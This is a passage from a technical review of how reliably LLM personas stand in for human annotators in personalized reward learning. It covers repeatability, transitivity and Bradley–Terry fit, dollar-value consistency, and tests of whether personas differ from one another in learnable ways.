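With Qwen3.8-27B, personas built with the common remedies reached 33–59% of human reliability. Their answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint in 14.9–18.1% of repeats, compared with 8.1% for real people. The people, unlike the personas, had ten days to change their minds, so the true difference in noise is probably larger.

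The researchers then steadied the personas by "sharpening", which makes the model's likely answers even more likely. Reliability rose to roughly the human level, but the correlations became less realistic. Their error increased from 1.46–1.87 to 2.24–2.54, compared with a difference of about 1.10 between two samples of real people. Without the randomness, each persona mostly followed its party's line, a stereotype that had been there before but was hidden by the noise.

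The study's solution, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each persona lasting quirks. Before the persona answers any questions, a random draw determines how closely it follows politics, which values matter to it, and where its views differ from those of people who share its politics. For example, one strong Democrat persona is noticeably more conservative than other Democrats on taxes and more liberal on regulating banks. These differences stay in the persona's description every time it answers, and they are more common in personas that pay little attention to politics.

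The method then sharpens the answers and adjusts them to match published totals for each party. Sharpening raises each probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results, which would turn a 60/40 split into about 94/6. The resulting personas reached 95% of human reliability with a correlation error of 1.68. At 90% of human reliability, the method had the lowest error of those compared in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. This is fairly good evidence because the researchers chose the settings on part of one survey and barely changed them for the others.

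Rewording the questions made every kind of persona less reliable. On Qwen, the new personas fell to 83% of human reliability, while the common remedies fell to between 32% and 44%.

The 33–59% range doesn't hold for all language models. On Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the same remedies gave 61–98% in that survey. On OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, every kind of persona was at least as reliable as people, but this model also had the most exaggerated correlations. Stronger models may still stereotype people even when their answers are consistent.

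These results also concern survey answers, not choices between chatbot responses. People may well have firmer views on taxes than on which of two explanations of a tax form reads better, so the percentages may not apply to those choices. The trade-off probably still does. A developer whose personas all choose alike can make them disagree more by raising the temperature, but only because each persona then answers less consistently when asked again.

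### Stable at what?

*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase et al., 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The researchers gave seven language models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and also tested the models without a persona. They wrote each persona in three versions meant to be equivalent and ran each combination 50 times. In every run, the model described a typical workday and completed an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three language models then rated the workday description without seeing the persona.

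The researchers split the variation in scores by its source:

| Source of variation | Questionnaire about itself | Ratings of the workday description |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Language model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Wording of the persona | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Everything else, including random variation between runs | 6.8% | 7.2% |

Differences between personas account for nearly all the variation in scores, partly because the researchers made the personas so different. On the questionnaire's 36-point scale, low-symptom personas averaged 1.2 and high-symptom ones 29.0. Ten personas with slightly different tastes in chatbot answers would vary much less, so the same amount of randomness would make up a larger share of the variation.

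The overall percentages also obscure a failed paraphrase test among moderate personas. These personas averaged 21.1 when the prompt described their symptoms in words and 15.1 when it gave the same symptoms as numerical ratings, even though wording accounts for only 0.5% of the variation overall. Moderate personas matter most for reward learning because few real users have extreme tastes.

In a second experiment, the models held conversations of 18 turns. The high-symptom personas' questionnaire scores barely changed, but the ratings of what they said fell from 17.5 after six turns to 14.0 at the end. The researchers note that the topic may have drifted, or that the raters may have treated longer texts differently. Still, a persona's steady description of itself is weak evidence that its behavior is steady. A developer who wants to know whether a persona consistently picks short answers should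 look at its choices rather than ask whether it likes short answers. The study did not retest humans, so it doesn't show how much variation would be normal.

### How repeatable should a persona be?

One reason to want high repeatability is that noisy answers increase the number of labels a developer needs. Suppose a persona has a usual answer to each pair and gives the other one at random with probability ε. Two answers to the same pair then agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so 85% agreement means that ε is about 0.08. To learn the persona's tastes as well as from noise-free answers, a developer needs at least 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is about 1.4 times at 85% agreement and 5 times at 60%. Personas are cheap to query, so developers can often afford the extra labels in training. Noise is more damaging when a personalized reward model has only 20 pairs per user.

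Perfect repetition would be ideal if the repeated answer were always the real person's usual one, because the developer would get that choice without the person's slips. But if the real bus driver is torn between two responses, a model at temperature 0 will still pick the same one every time, and the developer will record a clear preference that the driver doesn't have.

If a persona always gives the same answer, its labels also don't show how strong its preference is. The Bradley–Terry model infers a small gap in reward when the choices between two responses are mixed. If every label on a pair favors the same response, no finite gap fits best, and training keeps widening the gap until something else stops it. A persona that repeats its answers can also still be incoherent, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A every time.

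The human level of consistency is a better target because the reward model will eventually have to serve people, who don't always give the same answer twice. It also exposes personas that look consistent only because the temperature was set to 0, or diverse only because it was raised. Bang and colleagues chose their settings with a penalty for being either less or more reliable than people. Human inconsistency also limits how closely a persona can match a person's labels. If the real driver repeats 85% of his choices, then under the same assumptions even a persona that always gives his usual answer will match only about 92% of his labels.

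To measure how consistent people are, a developer has to ask some real people about the same pairs twice, swapping the order for some of them. If the second round comes too soon, people remember their answers and seem more consistent than they are. If it comes much later, some will have changed their minds. Bang and colleagues therefore treat human retest figures as a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are. One of their three benchmarks had a two-year gap between rounds.

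The developer should also check which questions get inconsistent answers. If the driver sometimes changes his answers about recipes but never about his son's schooling, a persona that does the opposite could match his repeat rate exactly and still misrepresent what he cares about.

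## Can a single reward function reproduce a persona's choices?

A persona can make the same choice every time it sees a given pair of answers and still make choices that no reward model can match. Suppose the bus driver's persona picks the more detailed of two answers, unless that answer is at least 200 words longer than the other. A developer has it compare five answers to one question, labeled A to E, which are 300, 250, 200, 150 and 100 words long. The longer answers are more detailed, so the persona picks the longer one in nine of the ten pairs. The exception is A against E, where the gap is 200 words and it picks E.

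A sensible person might well follow this rule, but the persona now prefers A to B, B to E, and E to A. No reward function can reproduce this cycle, because preferences based on scores are transitive. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than E, then A must score higher than E.

A reward model trained on these choices will still produce scores, because training fits the choices as closely as it can and raises no error when they contradict each other. If the developer collects equally many labels on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1 for A and B, 0 for C, and −1 for D and E. These rewards predict seven of the ten choices correctly and leave two pairs tied. They also imply an 88% chance that the persona prefers A to E, though it never does.

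### Counting the cycles

Three responses that beat one another in a circle form a circular triad. In 1940, the statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith proposed counting these triads to test how reliable a judge is. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, apply their measure to language models:

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

T is the number of circular triads, and T_max is the largest number possible with n responses, which is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. A ζ of 1 means the choices fit a single ranking perfectly.

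T can be calculated from the number of wins each response has, without inspecting every triad. In a triad without a cycle, exactly one response beats both of the others, so a response with s wins is the winner of s(s − 1)/2 such triads. Summing over all responses gives the number of triads without a cycle, and the remaining triads are circular. In the example, the five responses have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, which gives 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 7 triads without a cycle. Five responses form ten triads, so T = 3. Since T_max = (125 − 5)/24 = 5, ζ = 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

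That is a very low score for a persona that followed its rule every time. All three cycles come from one choice, E over A. If the persona had picked A over E, ζ would be 1. ζ would still be 1 if the persona had also picked B over A by mistake, because those choices fit the ranking B, A, C, D, E. A high ζ therefore doesn't rule out errors that fit some ranking.

The score also depends heavily on the number of responses. Random pairwise choices among three responses form a cycle a quarter of the time, so a persona that answers at random averages a ζ of 0.5 on five responses, which is higher than our rule-following persona's score. On 30 responses, random answers average about 0.09. A developer who reports ζ should also report the average for random answers on the same number of responses.

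### When the choices vary

Personas don't always repeat their choices, so the developer often has probabilities instead of a single winner for each pair. Suppose the persona picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. Three standard conditions disagree about how often it should pick A over C:

| Condition | Required P(A over C) |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 0.5 |
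| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 0.8, the larger of the other two probabilities |
| Bradley–Terry model | About 0.90 |

Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever choices depend only on the gap in reward and a larger gap makes the choice more reliable. The gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the persona should choose between A and C at least as reliably as it does in either of the other pairs. The Bradley–Terry model specifies exactly how reliable that choice should be. The odds for the other two pairs multiply, giving 4 × 2.33 ≈ 9.33, or a probability of 0.90.

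If the persona picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, but A over C only 60% of the time, Bradley–Terry training can't reproduce all three probabilities. The best fit gives 67%, 57% and 73%, which misses each by 13 points, and more labels on the same pairs won't reduce these errors.

The developer can test the fit because five responses form ten pairs but have only four independent reward gaps, so the labels can depart from the model in six ways. Some misfit is always due to chance. To check whether chance could explain all of it, the developer can fit the model, use it to simulate the same number of labels many times, and count how often the simulated labels fit at least as badly as the real ones. The developer can also hold out some pairs and check whether the fitted rewards predict their labels.

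A persona that fails these tests may still have a single ranking. Suppose it values response A at 2 and response B at 1 every time, but response C is a joke whose value varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 3. The persona will always pick A over B, but it will pick B over C only 63% of the time and A over C 75% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires 100% for that last pair. The average values still rank the responses A, B, C, but the assumption that every response is equally easy to judge is false.

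### How often do language models contradict themselves?

Pokharel and colleagues had three small models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families make decisions about scarce services. In three datasets from St. Louis, the models judged which of two households seeking homeless services was more vulnerable. In a fourth, they chose which of two emergency patients should be seen first. The researchers sampled 40% of the possible pairs, randomized the order within each pair, and ran the models at a low temperature of 0.1.

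ζ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93. With hundreds of cases to rank, that means about 2–5% of triads were circular, compared with 25% for coin flips. The models were thus far from random, but they contradicted themselves too often for anyone to treat their choices as a clean ranking.

The researchers also ranked the cases twice from separate samples of pairs and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four datasets, although its lead was under 0.002 on two of them. Yet it had the lowest ζ on three of the four. On the family dataset, its τ was 0.93 but its ζ was only 0.79. This can happen because each family's position depends on comparisons with hundreds of others, so the contradictions largely average out. Getting the same ranking twice therefore doesn't show that one reward function explains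 the choices behind it.

Pokharel and colleagues go further and argue that the models' errors don't behave like Bradley–Terry noise. They prove that if rewards are evenly spaced, the share of circular triads falls rapidly as items are added, and find that the models' share stayed flat. But their smaller sets were random subsets of the larger ones. A triad from a random subset is as likely to be circular as one from the whole set, so the share would have stayed flat for any judge. Their ζ values are compatible with ordinary noise around a single reward function.

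### One noisy ranking or several clean ones?

Researchers need repeated choices on every pair to separate noise from a real misfit. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) collected such choices from seven openly available models on four sets of 50 items. The models picked the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions, with random letters as labels.

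For each triad, the researchers calculated how far the models' choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. To estimate the shortfall that chance alone would produce, they simulated choices that depended only on the difference between two items' Borda counts. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models' shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

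The shortfall remained when the researchers analyzed each combination of order and wording separately. The median shortfall beyond what chance would produce ranged from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. On jokes, probably the closest of the four tasks to judging chatbot responses, it was 1 to 6 points.

The separate analyses are good evidence that the mix of wordings didn't cause the violations. They are weaker evidence that item order didn't cause them, because a model that favors whichever item comes first can produce cycles when the order is fixed. The combined data handle order better because they include each pair equally often in both orders, which cancels out this bias if it is the same for all items.

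Chawla and colleagues infer that a model's choices come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, in which each answer comes from either a randomly picked ranking or a coin flip. On held-out pairs, the mixture usually predicted choices at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

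The extra rankings needn't represent different values. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, two of the rankings of cities by population put Denver third, and the dominant one put it 41st. Denver is the 19th largest US city, so the difference between these rankings reflects factual errors.

Multiple rankings also can't explain all the violations. In nine of the 28 combinations of model and task, the mixture reduced to roughly one ranking, even though the earlier test had found violations there too. Some of these violations may come from items that are harder to judge, like the joke in the example above. The paper acknowledges that its method can't separate multiple rankings from errors that are correlated across items. Its evidence that a single Bradley–Terry reward function fits these choices poorly is therefore fairly strong, but its evidence for the cause is weaker.

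If the labels from one persona mix two rankings, a reward model will average them, just as a pooled reward model averages two people's preferences. A personalized reward model has the same problem, because the labels from both rankings have the same persona identifier.

### Do stated dollar values add up?

Some developers ask a model how much a person would value something, not just which option the person would choose. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such amounts fit together. The researchers, from Cornell and Georgia Tech, gave six models a short statement of what someone wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. One statement, for example, describes a traveler who mainly wants a low fare and will put up with some inconvenience to get it. In separate prompts, they then asked two kinds of question:

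- What is the most this person would pay for this item?
- Given two items with listed prices, how much would the second price have to change to make the person indifferent between them?

Suppose flight A costs $220 and flight B costs $360. The model estimates that the person would pay at most $400 for A and $450 for B. Buying A would leave the person $180 better off and buying B only $90, so B should have to become $90 cheaper before the person would switch to it. If the model's direct estimate of that price drop is $40, the two estimates differ by $50.

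The paper's self-consistency hypothesis is that every item x has one dollar value U(x) that explains both kinds of answer. Averaged over repeated calls, the answer to the first question should be U(x). For item x at price p and item y at price q, the answer to the second should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Under the hypothesis, the values can depend on an item's features in any way, so a model can't fail just because its preferences are complicated. To measure misfit, Ford and colleagues chose the values that came closest to all the average answers for one statement. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is roughly how many dollars these values are off by.

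They also ran two local tests. One compares the direct answer about A and B with the sum of the answers for A to M and M to B, where M is a third offer. The other compares the direct answer with the difference between the two maximum prices, as in the flight example.

Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. There were nine groups of questions, one for each of three statements in three domains. The researchers could reject self-consistency in all nine groups for five models, and in four groups for Qwen 3.6 27B.

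| Model | RMSE, flights | RMSE, apartments | RMSE, hotels | Direct answer differs from maximum prices (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 |

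The RMSE figures are percentages of the average listed price, and the last column counts statistically significant differences. Qwen had the largest errors for flights and hotels, even though it had the fewest significant differences. Its repeated answers probably varied more, which makes a misfit harder to establish. A developer choosing a labeling model should therefore consider the size of the errors as well as the number of significant differences.

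Results were less uniform on the test that goes through a third offer, which models failed in 6–69% of 96 comparisons each. In an additional check, errors grew when the researchers split one change, such as a shorter flight, into smaller steps. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. This result comes from only four examples, but it suggests that adding up many small judgments may not give a reliable estimate of a large change.

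### Does the result depend on how people value money?

These tests assume quasi-linear utility, which means the first dollar someone spends matters as much as the thousandth. People on a budget don't value money this way, so they can fail the tests even when their choices are perfectly consistent.

Suppose the pain of paying grows with the square of the price. The bus driver would pay at most $400 for a five-star hotel room and $50 for a half-star one. He compares a five-star room at $1,000 with a half-star room at $100, and we ask how much more the half-star room could cost before he would be indifferent. Under the audit's assumption, the five-star room is overpriced by $600 and the half-star room by $50, so the answer should be $550. His real answer, z, solves

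400² − 1000² = 50² − (100 + z)²

which gives z ≈ $818. He misses the predicted answer by $268, or 49% of the two rooms' average price, even though he has a single fixed utility function.

The audit used hotel prices of $100, $550 and $1,000, which makes the assumption least plausible for hotels. The largest errors in the table come from this domain, so they are weak evidence of incoherence. The flight results are more convincing because the reference fares only ranged from $220 to $520, but the errors were small, at $8–18 on an average fare of about $370.

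Preferring M to A, B to M, and A to B would contradict any utility function, whatever we assume about money. This pattern appeared clearly in only seven of 576 comparisons across the six models, so the audit provides little evidence that the models' preferences go in circles. It mainly shows that the dollar amounts depend on how the question is asked, which Ford and colleagues also emphasize.

Developers avoid this problem if they train only on a persona's choices between responses. If they also use numerical ratings, they should check that the ratings agree with the choices before fitting one reward function to both.

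### How far do these results apply to personas?

None of the three studies used a full persona. The preference statements in the dollar audit come closest, but they are one or two sentences long and don't describe who the person is. In the study of multiple rankings, half of the instructions gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian, and violations appeared with and without the role. The models ranking households and patients had no role beyond helping with the decision. None of the studies used chatbot responses as the items.

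A persona's description could affect how coherent its choices are. A persona with one strong taste, like the eight in P-SOUPS that each want the same style on every subject, may separate responses clearly and produce few cycles. Two competing tastes can produce cycles, as the bus driver's liking for detail and dislike of length did. The simulated users in *PersonalLLM* can't produce cycles, but a developer has to test written personas for them.

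### Are people any better?

The classic psychological evidence that people's preferences can form cycles comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He argued that inconsistency alone can't explain a cycle in the options a person chooses most often from each pair, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. His evidence was less general than its fame suggests, because he pretested 22 people and kept only the eight whose choices were most intransitive for the main experiment, where not all eight were intransitive.

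Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, reconsidered his data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argue that there is no clear evidence of intransitive preferences once researchers properly model how choices vary. A person's ranking may be transitive at every moment but change from one moment to the next. Ford and colleagues summarize this work as showing that gross violations of transitivity are rare after accounting for noise.

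Butler and Pogrebna (2018) dispute that cycles are so rare in *Predictably intransitive preferences*. They designed sets of lotteries to produce cycles, with A usually paying more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. They found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choices, even after considering explanations based on noise. Ordinary choices rarely have this structure, so the result is better evidence that people can have cyclic preferences than of how often they do.

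Even if the defense of human transitivity is right, the Bradley–Terry model can still fail to reproduce a person's choices. Suppose someone has three equally common moods, in which she ranks three responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Every choice comes from a transitive ranking, but overall she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

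Researchers who allow for changing rankings use a different condition. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, which applies it to language models, gives it as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The woman with three moods passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, even though her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity. Someone with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.55 has majority choices that form a consistent ranking, but fails because the sum is 1.25. A developer could use this condition to check whether a persona is as coherent as a person. To check whether a single reward function will fit, they should use strong stochastic transitivity or test the Bradley–Terry fit directly.

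As with repeatability, human performance is the right comparison for deciding how much misfit to accept. If real users' choices also form a few cycles, a persona with none is easier to learn from but no more realistic. However, the human studies mostly concern gambles, and the dollar audit collected no human answers. Chawla and colleagues' human data on moral dilemmas pool many people's choices, so several rankings in those data could belong to different people.

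### Many datasets can't fail the test

A circular triad requires three responses to the same prompt and a choice between the responses in each pair. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt. *PERSONA*, for instance, pairs each first draft with its rewrite. If no response appears in more than one pair and each pair has one label, any set of labels, even a random one, can be reproduced by some reward function, so a developer learns nothing about the persona from finding no cycles in such data.

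Having more responses doesn't help test transitivity if the pairs come from ratings. PRISM's pairs for an opening message, for example, are transitive because ratings are numbers, whether or not the participant's direct choices would be.

Randomly sampling pairs also sharply reduces the number of complete triads. If a developer collects each pair with probability p, all three pairs of a triad are present with probability p³, so collecting 40% of pairs would leave 6.4% of triads complete on average. With the 30 items that Pokharel and colleagues used for a smaller test, about 260 of the 4,060 triads would still be complete, and the circular share of those is an unbiased estimate of the share in the full set. With eight responses to a prompt, only three or four of the 56 triads would be complete.

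With personas, it is better to use fewer prompts and ask about every pair of responses. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 56 queries per prompt. Twenty prompts would take 1,120 queries per persona, which is too many for most human volunteers but not for a language model.

### Perfectly ordered choices have no reward sizes

Even if a persona passes every test, its choices may not determine its rewards. If it always prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, no finite rewards fit best, just as with a single pair that always gets the same answer. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit these choices well, but 20, 10 and 0 fit better. The relative sizes of the gaps are also unknown, since rewards of 20, 19 and 0 give the same order.

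Finite reward estimates exist only if a chain of wins leads from every response to every other one. Chawla and colleagues had to check this before using the human data on moral dilemmas, and found that only 54 of the 60 types of person were connected in this way. The bus driver's persona from the start of this section meets the condition because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E, and E beats A. If it had picked A over E, its choices would have been perfectly coherent, but the estimated rewards would have been infinite.

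In practice, developers stop the rewards from growing by ending training early or penalizing large values. This keeps the estimates finite, but their size then depends partly on when training ends or how strong the penalty is. Suppose a developer assumes in advance, as Chawla and colleagues do, that reward gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the persona always picks A over B, the most probable gap is 0.40 after one label, 1.6 after ten and 3.4 after a hundred. The estimate grows because the developer has collected more labels, even though the persona is no surer of its choice.

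Raising the temperature makes the choices vary, which can give finite reward gaps, but the temperature then determines their scale. For a model that answers with a single word, doubling the temperature halves every gap. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, so the developer can learn that the persona's preference for A over B is stronger than its preference for B over C, but not how much either difference would matter to a real person.

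This matters little if the developer only uses the reward model to pick the best of several responses, because that depends on how the model ranks them. But when the developer trains a chatbot to increase its average reward, inflated gaps on some prompts can outweigh many smaller improvements on others. To set a more realistic scale, the developer can choose the temperature at which the persona's choices vary about as much as real people's.

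## Do the personas differ from one another in ways a reward model can learn?

Personalized reward learning needs personas that disagree in patterns that carry over to new pairs. The bus driver's persona and every other persona in the set could answer repeated questions consistently and rank all responses without cycles, yet all produce the same ranking. A pooled reward model would then fit their preferences as well as a personalized one.

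### Counting disagreements

Dong and colleagues describe a preference dataset with three measures, all of which require several users to judge the same pairs:

- The divergence rate is the share of pairs on which at least one user disagrees with the others.
- The high-divergence rate is the share of pairs on which at least 30% of users depart from the majority.
- Majority agreement is how often one user's choice matches the majority's. Someone who scores below 50% counts as a minority user.

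Suppose five personas each judge the same four pairs:

| Persona | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | 100% |
| 2 | A | A | A | B | 75% |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | 100% |
| 4 | A | A | B | A | 75% |
| 5 | A | B | B | B | 25% |
| Share departing from the majority | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | |

Three of the four pairs produce some disagreement, so the divergence rate is 75%. Two of the four reach the 30% threshold, so the high-divergence rate is 50%. The fifth persona is a minority user.

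The divergence rate grows with the number of personas, even if they all have the same tastes. Suppose every persona prefers A on every pair but picks B by mistake 5% of the time. Five such personas will disagree on 23% of pairs, and fifty will disagree on 92%. A developer should therefore compare divergence rates only between sets of the same size, or report how often two randomly chosen personas differ. That figure is 40% in the table above and 9.5% for the personas in this example, however many there are.

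Dong and colleagues applied their measures to three datasets:

| Dataset | Users | Divergence rate | High-divergence rate | Majority agreement, lowest to highest user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The P-SOUPS rates follow from its opposite instructions. P-SOUPS has six users here, presumably one for each instruction. The PersonalLLM users are eight existing reward models. Only the TL;DR dataset has real people, the five annotators who compared the most summaries of Reddit posts.

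The two rates for PersonalLLM are far apart because a pair counts as highly divergent only if at least three of the eight users disagree with the majority, and on most pairs only one or two do. One user disagrees with the majority on 67% of pairs, which is about three-quarters of the pairs with any disagreement. Much of the 87% therefore comes from this one user, and a developer who saw only that figure might overestimate how much the eight users' tastes vary.

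### Room for personalization

Disagreement is useful only to the extent that a personalized model can predict it. Dong and colleagues define the "room for personalization" as the gap between a pooled reward model's accuracy and individual users' consistency.

In the example, a pooled model can at best predict the majority's choice, which matches 15 of the 20 labels, an accuracy of 0.75. If the personas are perfectly consistent, personalization can raise accuracy by at most 0.25. If their inconsistency limits any model to 0.85, it can raise accuracy by at most 0.10.

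If the 0.85 figure is the rate at which personas repeat their answers, it understates how accurate a model can be. By the earlier calculation, a model could then match about 92% of the labels, which would leave a gap of 0.17.

The lower limit can mislead too, because a pooled model may be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to individual taste. On TL;DR, the majority's choice matched each annotator's at least 81% of the time, but the pooled reward model reached only 64%. Most of the gap between 64% and perfect accuracy therefore exists because the model failed to learn what the annotators agreed on. A better pooled model could close that part of the gap without any information about individual annotators.

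### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues then compared eight methods, most of them built on Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. The table gives the share of held-out choices each method predicted correctly after training on the largest amount of data.

| Method | How it uses the user | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | Not at all, and with no further training | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
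| Pooled reward model | Not at all | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Retrieval | Shows a language model three of the user's past choices on similar prompts | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Conditional model | Puts the user's identifier before the prompt | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | Compresses the user's past choices into a hidden variable | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Group preference optimization (GPO) | Trains across users to predict choices from a few examples | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
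| Individual models | Trains a separate reward model for each user | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| User vectors | Learns a vector for each user, plus a generic user | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The paper's main finding is that methods can differ by up to 36% when users strongly disagree. This fits the P-SOUPS column, where user vectors reached 0.86 and the conditional model reached 0.50.

The best method's gain over the pooled model was 0.37 on P-SOUPS, 0.14 on PersonalLLM and 0.04 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues say this confirms that the room for personalization predicts the gain. The gains are in the expected order, but three datasets are fairly weak evidence for a general rule, especially since two of them were built from perfectly consistent simulated users.

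The table better supports the conclusion that a method can fail even when the differences are learnable. A developer who tried only the conditional model or GPO on P-SOUPS would have concluded that the personas differ at random. The amount of data also matters. With 1,000 training samples, user vectors scored 0.55 on P-SOUPS and individual models scored 0.74. With 10,000, user vectors scored higher, at 0.83 to 0.79.

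A high average accuracy can also hide poor predictions for the user who most needs personalization. User vectors had the best average, but they skewed predictions for PersonalLLM's minority user toward everyone else's tastes. They predicted 57% of that user's choices, compared with 35% for the pooled model, 71% for individual models and 81% for GPO.

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of general ability as a reward model adapts to one user. They started from a reward model that scored 0.92 on the safety part of RewardBench and 0.84 on reasoning. After they trained it separately for each P-SOUPS user, the average scores fell to 0.82 and 0.77. But a pooled model trained on the same labels fell further, to 0.70 and 0.58, so the contradictory style labels in P-SOUPS are a more likely cause of the loss than personalization.

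### Random labels disagree too

If the five personas chose by coin flip, they would disagree on 94% of pairs, and on 62.5% at least two of the five would depart from the majority. Both figures are higher than for the personas in the first table. Each coin-flipping persona would still agree with the majority 69% of the time on average, because its own vote counts toward that majority. A developer who assumed the personas were perfectly consistent would therefore calculate a room for personalization of 0.31, which is also higher than in the example.

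Asking a persona the same question twice can expose labels chosen at random, but not arbitrary labels that stay the same each time. At temperature 0, a labeling model might decide close calls based on an irrelevant detail in the persona, such as a street name. The persona would then repeat every answer and disagree with other personas, but its choices on one set of pairs would not help predict its choices on the next.

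A developer can rule out these explanations with three controls: labels made without a persona, labels with shuffled identities, and a test of whether personalization helps on new data.

### Labels without a persona

The first control is to have the labeling model judge the same pairs several times without a persona, at the same temperature. If five runs without a persona disagree as often as five personas do, the personas' disagreement could be only noise. If nearly all the personas' labels match the model's default choice, the persona descriptions have little effect.

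Personas often seem to change a model's judgments very little. In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), language models rated the relevance of search results while playing different kinds of assessor. For most models, the ratings stayed close to those of a standard judge without a persona. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, but its ratings were unstable under nearly every persona, so a large change from the default doesn't prove that the model has understood the person it is playing.

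A second baseline uses one generic persona for every case, which separates the effect of having a persona from the effect of having the right one. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) used language models to predict which version of a shopping page would do better. For predictions about subscriptions, accuracy was 0.40 with a single generic shopper persona and 0.65 with no persona.

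The study attributes its full method's success to the diversity of its 935 personas, but having many different personas was evidently not enough without information about how they behave. Accuracy on subscriptions was 0.80 when the personas included full behavioral profiles and 0.30 when the same personas included only demographics.

### Shuffled identities

In the second control, the developer randomly reassigns each pair's labels among the personas that judged it, then trains the personalized reward model again. The number of votes for each response stays the same, so the divergence rates don't change. If the personalized model predicts held-out labels as well after shuffling as before, it has learned nothing about the individual personas.

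The first table shows why this takes more than a few pairs. The fifth persona dissents on all three divergent pairs, which could reflect a distinctive taste or chance. If we shuffle each pair's labels among the personas, the persona that gets the only B on pair 2 has a 2/5 chance of also getting a B on pair 3, and the same chance on pair 4. One persona therefore gets all three dissents in 16% of shuffles. The same pattern over a hundred pairs would almost never arise by chance.

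Shuffling within pairs works only when several personas have judged each pair, which isn't the case in *PERSONA*, for example. A common substitute is to leave the trained model alone and give it the wrong user's identifier or history at test time. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, found that this can badly exaggerate the value of knowing the user. Their model sorted news articles into categories with the help of the user's earlier articles:

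| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, with a model trained to work without it | 77.1% |

Replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but the user's own history improved accuracy by only 2.3 points over a model that had never relied on one. Most of the drop occurred because a history about other topics was misleading. The category labels of the earlier articles alone reproduced 86% of the drop.

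For people who appeared in the training data, the user's own history also gave a 3.2-point advantage over a similar user's. For new people, the advantage was 0.65 points, with an interval that included zero. Categorizing news differs from choosing between chatbot responses, but the same problem would arise with personas. If a developer gives the model Ida's identifier for Tom's choices, the model will predict the opposite of what Tom's persona wants and do worse than a model that has no information about either. The swap shows that the model uses the identifier, but measuring the identifier's benefit requires a comparison with a pooled model.

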